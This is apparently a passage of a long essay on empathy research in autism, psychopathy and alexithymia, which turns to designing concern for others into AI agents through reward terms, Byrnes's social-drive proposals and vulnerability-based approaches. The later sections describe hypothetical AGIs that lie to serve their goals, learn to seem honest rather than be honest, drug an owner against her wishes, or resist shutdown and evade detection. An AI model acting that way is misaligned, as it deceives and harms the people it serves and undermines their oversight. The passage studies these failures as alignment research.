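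This could mean that autistic people differ mainly in how they regulate arousal, and less in whether they become aroused. An autistic person might react quite typically to a film of someone crying but find it harder to stay calm when the person crying is in the room and expects an answer. The meta-analysis covered social stimuli in general, though, so it can't show that this happens with distress.

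Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that autistic people share others' feelings to a typical degree. They asked participants to rate how much they shared the feelings of people in photographs. Autistic participants' ratings were only about 0.06 standard deviations lower on average, and the data increased the odds that the difference was negligible about 17-fold. The groups also reported similar levels of arousal in response to the photographs.

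The two groups differed more in how they reacted to different emotions. Both shared positive feelings more than negative ones, but the gap was 0.65 standard deviations among non-autistic participants and 0.46 among autistic participants. The groups gave similar ratings for negative expressions, but non-autistic participants gave higher ratings for positive ones. Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues suggest that a smaller gap between positive and negative feelings could make social exchanges harder. However, in the earlier study of adolescents, the groups differed in sharing negative emotions instead, so it is too early to rely much on either pattern.

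Kimmig and colleagues, however, found in *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* that autistic adults scored lower on both kinds of empathy in the text-based test. Their weaker reactions to events they imagined happening to themselves accounted for roughly two-thirds of the difference in affective empathy. The researchers did not measure alexithymia, which might explain some of these weaker reactions.

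The result also depends on using non-autistic people's average reactions as the standard. In a further analysis, the researchers instead used the average reactions of other autistic participants and measured how strongly ratings changed with the situation. The groups no longer differed significantly in empathy, though the autistic participants still reacted less when they imagined themselves in the situations. Some of the apparent lack of empathy may therefore be a difference in which situations people find upsetting or pleasant.

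### When distress looks like coldness

Suppose a teenager's sister comes home in tears, and the noise and tension upset him so much that he goes to his room and puts on headphones. She might reasonably conclude that he doesn't care, although if he didn't care, her crying would bother him less and he would have less reason to leave. The strong feelings that Smith attributed to autistic people could look like coldness in this way, and the same can happen with non-autistic people.

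His later behavior might help distinguish the two explanations. If he comes back once the house is quiet, or sends her a message from his room, he probably wanted to help but couldn't bear to stay. If he never mentions it again, he may not have been concerned, or he may not have known what to say. His sister could find out more by asking for something specific, such as a cup of tea, which he could make without sitting with her while she cried.

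Managing one's own arousal seems to make concern for others easier. Decety and colleagues cite observations of young children who quickly felt others' distress but regulated their emotions well, so their arousal motivated them to help instead of overwhelming them. Simply Psychology's *Empathy, Sympathy, And Emotion Regulation*, a summary of a 2024 meta-analysis of children and adolescents, suggests that regulation may support sympathy by letting people attend to what someone else needs, whereas its relationship with sharing feelings is less clear. The overall association was small, so good regulation doesn't guarantee sympathy.

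It is less clear whether autistic people feel more distress than others on average. Kimmig and colleagues found no sign of stronger reactions in their autistic group. An older study, *Psychophysiological indicators of empathy, social interaction, and attention in children with autism* (1999), predicted that autistic children would respond to crying with anxiety, but they didn't. However, Kimmig's test used written sentences, and reading about someone's loss is much less overwhelming than standing beside them, so the test may have been unlikely to produce the kind of distress that makes people leave. An average can also hide a minority who are very strongly affected by other people's distress. Distress plausibly explains why some autistic people withdraw, but we shouldn't assume it does for all of them.

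### Sharing a feeling without caring, and caring without sharing

The teenager shares his sister's distress, or something close to it, and it drives him away. Sharing more of it would make him less useful to her unless he could also cope with it. The nurse on the icy pavement may share very little of the man's pain and still do everything he needs. If sharing and concern can vary separately, a single score for "affective empathy" could misdescribe both people.

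Many definitions of empathy combine feeling distress at another's distress with caring about it. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* defines affective empathy as both the tendency to feel that distress and the motivation to respond appropriately. Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues separate the two, but the test they used measures only shared feeling and arousal, so near-equal scores in autistic and non-autistic people are little evidence of how much concern either group feels.

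Psychopathy provides some evidence that sharing can occur without much concern. Decety and colleagues describe an experiment in which students high in psychopathic traits showed stronger motor responses than other students to videos of a needle pricking a hand. In another, young offenders high in these traits showed stronger motor responses to people's injuries but a weaker early emotional response in their brain activity. It therefore seems possible to mirror another person's body automatically, at least to some extent, with little concern for that person. This is a limited kind of sharing, since tensing one's own hand is different from feeling hurt. Brazil and colleagues found that psychopathic traits had a unique relationship with low concern but not with low sharing, which is more direct evidence, although it depends on self-report.

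In autism the pattern may be reversed. Kimmig and colleagues point out that weaker emotional reactions don't necessarily make autistic people less helpful. They cite research in which autistic people made decisions based on principles, such as dividing resources fairly no matter how close they were to the recipient. A person who shares fairly with a stranger may do so out of concern, respect for a rule, or both. We can't tell which from her behaviour, but it does show that a low score for shared feeling is a poor reason to expect selfishness.

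None of these autism studies measured concern well enough to show that it is typical. Ratings of how positive or negative someone feels are especially unhelpful because shared sadness, worry about oneself and concern for a friend are all unpleasant. Kimmig and colleagues recommend adding a measure of the wish and ability to help. A better experiment would record arousal, ask participants what they felt and for whom, and then give them a chance to help or leave. Without that choice, researchers can't tell whether strong feelings would make a person approach or withdraw.

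### Low empathy and harm to others

If a response to distress inhibits violence, people with little empathy should be more aggressive, and they are, but only slightly. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014), a meta-analysis of 106 effect sizes from adults, found a correlation of −0.11 between empathy and aggression. If both traits follow bell curves, about 54% of people with below-average empathy would be more aggressive than average, compared with about 46% of people with above-average empathy.

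*Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits* (Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) found similar results in children and adolescents, but callous-unemotional traits predicted aggression better than empathy did. *The relation of empathy and defending in bullying*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies, examined whether more empathetic people were more likely to defend victims of bullying.

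| Source | Relationship | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Vachon and colleagues | Empathy and all aggression, adults | −0.11 |
| Vachon and colleagues | Empathy and verbal aggression, adults | −0.20 |
| Vachon and colleagues | Empathy and physical aggression, adults | −0.12 |
| Vachon and colleagues | Empathy and sexual aggression, adults | −0.09 |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Empathy and aggression, young people | −0.06 to −0.26 |
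| Ritchie and colleagues | Callous-unemotional traits and aggression, young people | 0.30 to 0.37 |
| *The relation of empathy and defending in bullying* | Empathy and defending victims | 0.31 to 0.33 |

Poor measurement probably partly explains why empathy is only weakly linked to aggression. Vachon and colleagues note that the field relies on a small number of self-report questionnaires. These ask about people's feelings in general, so they can miss that someone who is usually kind may feel nothing for a person he is furious with. Many also treat indifference as the lowest level of empathy, so they can't distinguish a person who is unmoved by pain from one who enjoys it.

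Measurement may be only part of the explanation. Most people who feel little for a stranger have no reason to hurt him, and fear of punishment or a belief that violence is wrong can restrain those who do. Callous-unemotional traits include low guilt as well as low concern, which may be why they predict aggression better. That stronger correlation could also be partly inflated because the same parent or teacher often rates both the callousness and the aggression.

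The idea that low concern is the main cause fits studies of offenders even less well. *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014), a meta-analysis with 6,631 participants, found that offenders differed from non-offenders by 0.43 standard deviations in cognitive empathy but only 0.19 in affective empathy. This resembles Campos and colleagues' results for antisocial groups, and less schooling could again explain some of the gap in cognitive empathy. But difficulty working out what others think may also contribute to offending.

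The results don't refute Blair's account, which concerns bodily responses to a victim's distress, not self-reports on a questionnaire. But they count against treating a low empathy score as a sign of danger, whether the person is autistic or high in psychopathic traits. The stronger relationship with defending victims also makes sense if concern mainly gives people a reason to help. Someone without it has one less reason to defend a bullied classmate, but would still need a motive to bully.

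## Recognising one's own emotions as a shared component

Asking people how they feel about someone else's distress only works if they can tell. People with alexithymia often can't. After an argument, for example, a woman might notice that her chest is tight and her hands are shaking, but not know whether she is angry, frightened or ill. Alexithymia could reduce both cognitive and affective empathy, because someone who can't recognise her own fear has little to draw on when she tries to recognise or share another person's. It is common in autism and tends to be higher in people with more psychopathic traits, so it might explain some of the low empathy scores in both.

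### Measuring alexithymia

Researchers usually measure alexithymia with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a questionnaire of 20 statements such as "I am often confused about what emotion I am feeling". Seven statements cover difficulty identifying feelings, five cover difficulty describing them, and eight cover externally oriented thinking, a habit of attending to outside events instead of feelings. *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia* (Bird, Silani and colleagues, 2010) estimates that alexithymia affects about 10% of the general population and that about half of autistic people have it severely.

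The Toronto scale relies on self-report, so people with poor insight into their feelings have to judge that insight themselves, and some may not realise that anything is unusual. Alkan Härtwig, Aust and colleagues (2020), in *No Words for Feelings?*, also collected ratings from a friend or relative of most participants. High scorers on the Toronto scale were about 1.2 standard deviations above low scorers on these outside ratings. The scale therefore measures something that other people can see, at least when researchers compare extreme groups.

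The total score is harder to interpret. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, analysed questionnaires from 713 Chinese students. Difficulty identifying feelings and difficulty describing them correlated at 0.69, but externally oriented thinking correlated with each at only about 0.25. So a man who knows he is sad but has little interest in feelings could get much the same total as a woman who can't make sense of her own moods.

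### The Self to Other Model of Empathy

In 2014 Geoffrey Bird and Essi Viding, who both worked on Lockwood's study, proposed the Self to Other Model of Empathy. Psychologists already thought that people use some of the same brain systems to have an emotion and to perceive it in someone else. But according to the review *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, earlier research had focused more on what people share than on how they share it.

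Suppose Anna has just been offered a job when her brother opens a letter and his face falls, because he has failed an exam. She can infer how he feels from two kinds of information. One part of the model classifies emotional cues, such as his expression and tone of voice. Another part estimates what he would feel in his situation, using theory of mind. Anna knows he expected to pass, so she can predict that he will be shocked as well as disappointed.

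Both inputs feed into a representation of emotion, the central part of the model. Anna uses the same representation for her own emotions, so when her brother's disappointment activates it, she feels some disappointment too. Experience could link the cue to the feeling. For example, a baby who cries when upset hears crying while feeling upset, and may come to associate the two.

The model also has a switch between self and other. By default, people process their own situation, and Anna's gives her a reason to celebrate. To empathise, she has to process her brother's situation instead, while recognising that the disappointment is his. If any of these parts fails, Anna will respond differently.

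| Faulty part | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Reading emotional cues | Anna misreads her brother's face but can respond if he tells her about the exam |
| Understanding situations | She responds to obvious sadness but doesn't expect any if he hides it |
| Representing emotions | She has trouble naming or sharing his disappointment and is often unsure what she feels herself |
| Switching between self and other | She stays absorbed in her own news, or takes on his distress as if it were hers |

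In this model, alexithymia is a fault in representing emotions. It should make emotions harder to recognise and share, but shouldn't affect the ability to work out beliefs that have little to do with emotion, such as where a girl thinks some chocolate is. The model doesn't explain concern, which Anna could lack even if she shared her brother's disappointment.

### Autism without the difference in alexithymia

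If alexithymia is much more common among autistic people, a study that simply compares autistic and non-autistic people is partly comparing people with and without alexithymia. Bird and colleagues tried to avoid this by selecting 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic men with similar alexithymia scores. Most of the men brought a partner, relative or friend, who sat beside the scanner with an electrode on one hand. An arrow on a screen showed whether this companion was about to receive a painful or a harmless electrical pulse, so the men didn't have to interpret facial expressions.

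The researchers measured how much more the left anterior insula responded to the companion's painful pulses than to the harmless ones. This difference was smaller in men with more alexithymia, whether they were autistic (r = −0.51) or not (r = −0.54). Once the researchers accounted for alexithymia, the two groups did not differ significantly. Among the autistic men, scores on the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule were unrelated to both alexithymia and the insula response, so alexithymia was probably not just a sign of more severe autism.

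A comparison between groups of 18 would usually miss a difference of half a standard deviation, so autism itself could still have a modest effect. The men's ratings of how unpleasant they found their companion's pain were almost unrelated to alexithymia. Bird and colleagues suggest that men high in alexithymia may have worked out which answers were expected and given those. But these men may instead have minded their companion's pain as much as the others did, and the insula response may have reflected how closely they attended to their own bodies.

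Even if alexithymia explains the whole effect, autistic people may not, on average, have typical affect sharing. Bird and colleagues would expect a weaker average insula response in a representative autistic sample, because more of its members would have alexithymia.

Later results are mixed. Raman, Ringold and colleagues (2023), in *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism*, tested about 110 children, half of them autistic. The autistic children reported more personal distress and less perspective taking, and alexithymia accounted for most of both differences. They were also worse at recognising facial expressions, but autism and alexithymia both contributed to that difference. Raman and colleagues also describe an imaging study by Lassalle and colleagues in which autistic people had weaker brain responses to others' pain, but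 the difference was no longer found after adjusting for alexithymia.

Mul, Stagg and colleagues studied 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults in *The Feeling of Me Feeling for You*. According to Raman and colleagues, alexithymia helped explain the difference in affective empathy but not the difference in cognitive empathy. Shah and colleagues found that autism predicted both kinds of empathy better than alexithymia did. Another imaging study found that alexithymia made no difference, but Lockwood and colleagues point out that its participants' alexithymia scores varied only about a third as much as those in Bird's study, which made any effect hard to detect.

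*A “fine-cuts” approach disentangling psychopathic, autistic and alexithymic traits* (Ayache, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results that are hardest to reconcile with the alexithymia explanation. Among 212 American adults, alexithymia correlated at −0.40 with self-reported cognitive empathy but only −0.04 with affective empathy. Autistic traits also predicted lower cognitive empathy when alexithymia was controlled for.

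### More distress and less concern

Wang and colleagues' results suggest one reason alexithymia might seem unrelated to affective empathy. Students with more autistic traits reported more personal distress (r = 0.28) and slightly less empathic concern (r = −0.13). Difficulty identifying feelings accounted for roughly a third of the link with distress, and externally oriented thinking for about a fifth of the link with concern. Difficulty describing feelings made no significant independent contribution to either link.

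If alexithymia goes with more distress and less concern, a score that combines the two could show almost no correlation with alexithymia. This might explain Ayache and colleagues' near-zero correlation, although they did not test this. Alkan Härtwig and colleagues found a similar pattern in 24 participants with high alexithymia and no history of mental illness. Compared with 26 controls, these participants reported less concern for people in photographs and more personal distress, and had weaker skin-conductance responses.

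Wang and colleagues explain the result for distress with the Self to Other Model. Someone who can't tell what she is feeling may have trouble telling whether the feeling started with her or with someone else, so another person's distress becomes her own. This is plausible, but general anxiety could also make people confused about their feelings and easily upset. A lack of interest in feelings could produce high scores for externally oriented thinking and low scores for concern without either causing the other. All the participants were students who reported no history of mental illness, so the pattern may differ in autistic people.

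### Alexithymia and psychopathic traits

Burghart and Mier's meta-analysis linked alexithymia to psychopathy, more strongly for its impulsive and antisocial traits than for its interpersonal and affective ones. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) then examined whether alexithymia could explain the link between psychopathy and low empathy. In the study, 315 people from the community and 50 patients in a German forensic hospital completed questionnaires. The empathy score combined concern, perspective taking and identification with fictional characters.

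Alexithymia statistically accounted for about a quarter of the relationship between psychopathy and low empathy in the community sample, and for nearly half in the hospital sample. The hospital figure is very imprecise because the sample was small and some of the scales were unreliable there. The patients reported more psychopathic traits than the community sample, but no more alexithymia.

Alexithymia explains much less of the low empathy associated with callousness. When Burghart and colleagues analysed the traits separately in the community sample, meanness had by far the strongest relationship with low empathy, and alexithymia accounted for only about 7% of that relationship. People high in boldness tended to have less alexithymia than others. So a callous, confident person might know exactly what he feels and have little concern for anyone else.

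Lockwood and colleagues' numbers are not very different from Burghart's, and both studies are compatible with alexithymia explaining a small part of the low affective response in psychopathy and leaving most of it unexplained. Lockwood and colleagues seem to disagree with Burghart's conclusion, because they wrote that alexithymia did not explain why people high in psychopathic traits responded less to emotional faces. But adding alexithymia to their analysis reduced the standardised coefficient for psychopathic traits by about a seventh, from −0.25 to −0.21. Alexithymia also had its own relationship with the response to faces (−0.20), though it was only just significant (p = 0.049).

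A possible source of alexithymia is poor interoception, the perception of signals from inside the body, such as a racing heart. Campos, Rocha and Barbosa (2023), in *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, asked 515 adults how much they noticed such signals and how accurately they thought they perceived them. Neither answer was related to any dimension of psychopathy after adjustment for alexithymia. People who thought they perceived their bodies accurately reported better cognitive empathy. Because the study did not test accuracy directly, for example by asking people to count their heartbeats, it provides little evidence about whether people high in psychopathic traits actually have poor interoception.

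### Why mediation does not show cause

Researchers who say that alexithymia "mediates" the link between psychopathy and empathy have usually multiplied two slopes. In Burghart and colleagues' community sample, each extra point of psychopathy was associated with 0.258 more points of alexithymia, and each extra point of alexithymia with 0.133 fewer points of empathy among people with the same psychopathy score. Multiplying these slopes gives an indirect effect of −0.034. Subtracting that from the total effect of −0.138 leaves a direct effect of −0.104.

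This calculation assumes that psychopathy affects alexithymia, which then affects empathy, but it doesn't test that order. The standardised indirect effect was −0.073. Swapping psychopathy and alexithymia gives a similar effect of about −0.068, based on the published correlations. Everyone answered the questionnaires at one point in time, so we can't tell from the data which order is right.

Other explanations would fit too. A child with little interest in other people may talk about feelings less and never learn to tell her own apart, in which case low empathy would cause alexithymia. A harsh upbringing could contribute to all three.

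The same uncertainty affects studies that adjust for alexithymia. Campos, Rocha and Barbosa made this adjustment, which would remove the effect they were looking for if poor interoception causes alexithymia and alexithymia then contributes to psychopathic traits. They found indirect relationships of this kind in an exploratory analysis, but advise caution in interpreting them.

A more informative study would teach people to recognise their own emotions and test whether their empathy improved more than that of people given other training. Burghart and colleagues cite evidence that such training can work in offenders, but say that research on it in psychopathy is lacking. Their conclusion that poor understanding of one's own emotions contributes to low empathy in psychopathy is a reasonable hypothesis, but their data can't confirm it.

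### Separate abilities with a part in common

The evidence that alexithymia affects cognitive empathy is weaker than one might expect from the idea of a shared representation. Alkan Härtwig and colleagues found that people with alexithymia had no difficulty naming other people's emotions, although the task in the scanner offered only two possible answers. Lockwood and colleagues found no significant relationship between alexithymia and performance on the triangle animations. However, the review *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes a study by Moriguchi and colleagues in which people with alexithymia did worse on similar animations.

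Lockwood's result fits the Self to Other Model better, because working out that one triangle is tricking another may not require representing an emotion. A shared component, if there is one, probably matters more for recognising and sharing emotions than for working out beliefs and intentions.

Two abilities can share a component and still fail separately if each also has parts of its own, but a fault in the shared component can impair both. An autistic person might represent emotions well but misjudge what a situation means to someone else. A person high in psychopathic traits might represent someone's fear correctly but not care about it. Cognitive and affective empathy would then doubly dissociate, yet alexithymia could still make it harder for either person to recognise and share emotions. Similarly, if an artificial agent's modelling and caring components used the same learned concept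 of distress, an error in that concept could make the agent misjudge how people felt and also care about the wrong thing.

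## Building a reward on a model of other people

The simplest way to make an artificial agent take account of someone else is to add that person's welfare to the agent's own score when it compares actions:

value of an action = own payoff + w × estimated welfare of the other

The agent's own payoff is what the action earns it directly, such as points for a finished chore. The modelling component estimates how the action would affect the other person. The caring component is the number w, which sets how much her welfare counts. An agent with w = 0 is indifferent to her, one with w = 1 gives her welfare the same weight as its own payoff, and one with a negative w gains when she is worse off. The coupling brings the estimate into the sum when the agent chooses an action.

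In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) trained simulated agents on a reward close to this one. An agent that held food earned reward for reducing the sum of its own energy shortfall and 0.5 times its partner's. They call the added term "homeostatic coupling", but it corresponds to w in the formula, not to the link between the estimate and the choice.

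### One choice, four robots

Suppose a household robot's owner has just fallen asleep after a night shift. If the robot vacuums now (action A), it earns 3 points, but she wakes up and loses 5. If it folds the laundry and vacuums later (action B), it earns 1 point and she gains 2, because she sleeps well and wakes to clean clothes.

| Robot | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (w = 0) | 3 + 0 × (−5) = 3 | 1 + 0 × 2 = 1 | A |
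| Mistaken about her welfare (w = 1) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 − 1 = 0 | A |
| Doesn't consult its model (w = 1) | 3 | 1 | A |
| Sound (w = 1) | 3 − 5 = −2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | B |

The mistaken robot predicts that a clean floor would please her (+2) and that waiting for it would annoy her (−1). The robot that doesn't consult its model could correctly answer, if asked, that the noise would wake her, but the program that picks its next chore never uses that prediction.

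Each fault needs a different repair. Raising w fixes the indifferent robot, which switches to B once w exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. It makes the mistaken robot worse, because A's lead over B is 2 + 3w, which grows from 2 points at w = 0 to 5 at w = 1. Raising w has no effect on the robot that ignores its model.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as welfare or how to measure it. If the modelling component output welfare values on a scale half as large, a w of 1 would have the same effect as a w of 0.5 on the original scale, so a designer can't check w without also checking the scale.

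### Why indifference is the default

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that researchers have worked out how the brain produces intelligence and have built an AGI that learns by reinforcement in a similar way and plans with the model it learns. The programmers can write any reward function they like, and Byrnes considers this their most important opportunity to influence what the AGI will want. In his scenario, the AGI is already powerful but indifferent to human welfare, and it lies whenever doing so serves its goals.

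Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that an agent which avoids damage to itself wouldn't keep avoiding damage to people, even if the similarity between the two led it to do so at first. He defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so came to seem good in itself. If the agent keeps learning, it will lose any desire that stops predicting reward. Suppose the household robot loses points when a drawer jams its own gripper. At first it might also avoid shutting the drawer on its owner's fingers. But it loses no points when she is hurt, so it would learn to treat the two cases differently.

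This is a good argument about agents that keep learning from a reward function based only on their own condition and tasks. Such an agent could still treat people well when doing so increased its reward. The argument applies less directly to language models, which learn much of their behaviour by predicting human writing. A researcher sympathetic to Byrnes writes in Asterisk that Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach true general intelligence, and concludes that if they do, Byrnes's model of the brain will have little to contribute to AI safety.

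### Reading feelings from unlabelled concepts

Adding w to the reward function has no effect unless the function also receives an estimate of the other person's welfare. That estimate is difficult to get because the patterns in a learned model are unlabeled. The robot's model might contain thousands of patterns, one of which becomes active when its owner is miserable, but the programmers wrote the reward function before the robot had learned any of them, so they couldn't have known which one it would be.

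Byrnes thinks evolution faced the same difficulty, which he calls the symbol grounding problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and learns concepts during life, and a "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains innate circuits and supplies rewards. Genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent a neighbour's bad day, yet activity in those neurons must somehow affect the innate circuits.

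His proposed solution starts with a person's own feelings. Suppose Leila has often been hurt. Each time, her Steering Subsystem registers the pain, and a small predictor learns which concepts tend to be active when she is in pain. The concepts don't need labels, because the predictor always sends its output along the same connection, and the innate circuits treat a signal there as pain.

Now Leila sees her neighbour Tom drop a box on his foot. Innate detectors for faces, voices and human movement register that she is thinking about a person, and this turns her attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. Her concepts of feelings then shift to fit the scene, so they represent Tom's pain. The predictor responds as it would to her own pain, but because the detectors have registered a person, the Steering Subsystem treats the signal as information about Tom.

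The predictor must not learn at that moment. If it did, feedback that Leila's own foot was fine would, after enough such cases, train it to stop responding to other people's injuries. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while she is attending to her own body, which avoids the unlearning he expects in an ordinary agent.

How Tom's pain then feels to Leila depends on two more signals. One tracks whether she regards him as a friend or an enemy, and reverses the effect if he is an enemy. The other is her momentary arousal on noticing him, which Byrnes thinks reflects how much is at stake for her in dealing with him and makes the effect stronger or weaker. In the formula, w would vary from person to person and moment to moment, and could be negative.

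Like the Self to Other Model, this account involves some of the same mechanisms for one's own feelings and other people's, but Leila doesn't have to feel any pain herself. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes calls the brief signal a "transient empathetic simulation" and suggests that it also underlies envy and pleasure at a rival's misfortune. Leila's own feelings would come to match Tom's only when the signal is strong and lasting. On this account, people can be concerned for someone without sharing his feelings, as the nurse on the icy pavement might be.

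The evidence for the whole mechanism is thin. Byrnes says he is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and probably oversimplified. Asterisk's essay cites animal research that supports part of the theory, including the discovery of hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant for mice and drive them to seek company. These findings suggest that innate circuits shape social behaviour, but not that any circuit reads another animal's feelings in this way. Byrnes also mentions that rats free trapped companions they are friendly towards, but concedes that the rats might simply find a happy squeak rewarding.

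Even if Byrnes is wrong about the hypothalamus, a designer could still use his idea in a machine by training a predictor on states with known labels and then applying it to other people.

### Byrnes's three ingredients

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes lists what an AGI would need for something like human social instincts. The first is a set of concepts that correspond to human emotions, with labels that the reward function can use. He considers three ways to get them. The AGI could have humanlike emotions itself, so that its own states supplied the labels, as Leila's pain does. It could watch many videos of people and form its own concepts of their emotions, which programmers would then find and label. Or programmers could write the concepts by hand, which he thinks hardly makes sense, because the hard part is connecting each emotion to everything that might indicate it.

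Byrnes leans towards having programmers find and label the learned concepts. But the AGI would go on learning, and a commenter on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* points out that if its concepts change, whatever reads them has to change too or it will gradually become less accurate. For example, programmers might label a pattern as "distress" when the AGI has only seen people cry. As it learns about people who hide their distress, it might start to represent distress with a different pattern, and the old label would then apply only to crying.

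The AGI must also use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. This second ingredient is all or much of the coupling. Byrnes suggests building in detectors for faces and voices, which ordinary machine learning can supply, and making it somewhat rewarding to pay attention to people. He would tune the detectors to humans and not to other animals, since most people want animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice from them. That would leave animals poorly protected whenever treating them well did require a sacrifice.

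The detectors would also determine whom the AGI could care about. If they missed some people, the AGI would be as indifferent to those people as most of us are to bacteria. If they responded to teddy bears, the AGI might spend resources on the bears' supposed happiness.

The third ingredient, the caring component, is that thoughts about people's feelings must produce reward. Byrnes thinks videos could provide the training for Sympathy Reward. He also wants Approval Reward, which the AGI would receive when it thought someone felt good about the AGI itself. That would require real conversations, because people in a video have no opinion of the AGI watching them.

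Byrnes can think of only one approach for each of the last two ingredients, and he calls the overall problem unsolved. The proposal is still more specific than the formula, which assumes that a usable estimate of welfare already exists. If he is right, producing that estimate in a form the reward function can use is much harder than choosing w.

### Pleasure against people's wishes

Byrnes also thinks an AGI with a strong Sympathy Reward and nothing to balance it would be dangerous. Sympathy Reward tracks how good people seem to feel, so an AGI that pursued it single-mindedly might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. In *Social drives 1*, he argues that sympathy gives people some motive to do similar things, such as secretly putting an antidepressant in an unhappy friend's drink, but most people don't because other motives are stronger.

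The household robot shows why adjusting w may not help. Suppose it has a third option, C, which is to put a euphoric drug in its owner's coffee. This earns the robot nothing but adds 10 to her pleasure, and she would be horrified if she knew. If the robot counts only pleasure, C is worth 10w, A is worth 3 − 5w, and B is worth 1 + 2w. Below w = 0.2 the robot vacuums and wakes her, and above 0.2 it drugs her. No value of w makes it fold the laundry. The robot could predict her pleasure correctly every time and still choose badly, because it treats her pleasure as her welfare.

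This also weakens one of Byrnes's more optimistic arguments. He reasons that a very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing and an extremely strong one would overwhelm every other motive, so some strength in between should do something useful without overwhelming the others. In the example, the robot goes directly from too little concern to the wrong kind. But Byrnes is discussing an AGI that also has Approval Reward, and even then he admits that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting.

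Approval Reward could help by giving the robot a reason to respect its owner's wishes. If the prospect of her disapproval took 8 points off C, then C would be worth 2 at w = 1, and the robot would choose B, which is worth 3. But a drug that gave her 20 points of pleasure would make C worth 12, even with the penalty. A fixed penalty fails once the agent finds a pleasure large enough to outweigh it, and a very capable agent would be good at finding one.

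Byrnes hopes that approval can become more than an external incentive. People who want others to think well of them often come to take pride in being honest or kind, and act that way even when nobody is watching. They may even care how a fictional character would judge them, though they can't improve that judgment by deceiving or brainwashing the character. An AGI that took pride in respecting people's choices might refuse to drug anyone, however much pleasure the drug would cause.

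It might instead learn to make people approve of it by any available means. Byrnes thinks it would probably be easier for an AGI to learn to seem honest than to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. Many people behave decently partly because they could be caught if they didn't, but an AGI far more capable than its owners could almost eliminate that risk. He currently thinks pride in one's virtues can survive a large difference in power, but only if the AGI develops it in the right way. He has some ideas about how, but no tested method.

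Byrnes suggests that the same brain circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval in people, depending on when it is active. Someone who makes eye contact or starts a conversation with you is usually thinking about you, so if the circuit responds mostly at those moments, you learn to want to be liked. He thinks many autistic people find these moments overwhelming and avoid them, but still react strongly to people who aren't paying them any attention. They would then have fairly typical compassion and a weaker wish for admiration. This resembles Smith's idea that autistic people avoid contact because they feel too much. Byrnes presents his explanation as tentative and offers no new data to support it.

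### Whether caring requires vulnerability

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that a term for other people's welfare isn't enough. They say that work on artificial empathy encourages antisocial behaviour by concentrating on recognising emotions and performing sympathy while neglecting affect. In their view, preventing harm requires an agent that is itself vulnerable. One of them, Antonio Damasio, says such an agent must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself" (quoted in Crable, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*).

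Crable describes how Damasio and Kingson Man proposed to make a machine vulnerable. Programmers would choose internal variables to represent its health and give it the goal of keeping them in balance, much as an animal regulates its temperature. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it.

However, being vulnerable doesn't make an agent care about others. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that deals with a kind of distress by returning to its charger, which restores its own balance. It has no concern for its owner's balance. People high in psychopathic traits are physically vulnerable too, yet on average they have less concern for others. If harmful actions upset a machine's balance, it is because its programmers designed it that way, and that part of the design does the same job as w.

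Yoshida and Man's simulations support the same conclusion, although Man is also an author of the 2023 paper. Their agents had to keep up their own energy levels. When an agent's reward depended only on its own state, it didn't help its partner, even if it could see what the partner needed. The environments were very simple, so the simulations can't rule out that care could emerge from vulnerability.

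*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed case that it could. The paper considers agents that can die, meaning they can enter a state they can't recover from. To avoid this over a long period, an agent should keep its options open, which the paper measures by "empowerment", roughly how many different futures the agent can bring about through its actions. Other agents can increase or reduce those options. An agent that depends on others therefore has a reason to keep them able to act, and may come to treat reliable partners almost as extensions of itself.

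This approach is attractive partly because it concerns what others can do, not just how they feel. An agent that protected people's options would have a reason not to drug the robot's owner or strap her to a table, since either would leave her with fewer options.

But the paper describes helping others as "instrumentally valuable". In the formula, w could therefore still be zero, and the other person's welfare would affect the choice only through the agent's own payoff. That would be a poor basis for elder care, one of the paper's main examples, because a frail man may be able to do very little for the robot that looks after him. If he has dementia, he may also be too unpredictable for the robot to treat as an extension of itself. The paper's argument is most convincing for agents of similar power that need each other, whereas the main worry about AGI is that it might not need us.

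A machine that works to stay alive also has a reason to resist being switched off. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to evade detection, and a machine designed to fear its own end would have this incentive from the start. Vulnerability might still help with Byrnes's first ingredient, since an agent could use its own states to label other people's, but that wouldn't mean caring requires vulnerability.

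### Merging self and other

Another approach is to make the agent represent other people much as it represents itself. If the robot used a single concept for damage to its gripper and damage to its owner's hand, it wouldn't need a separate term for her welfare, because its aversion to damage would cover both. Some researchers have tried training language models to have this kind of "self-other overlap".

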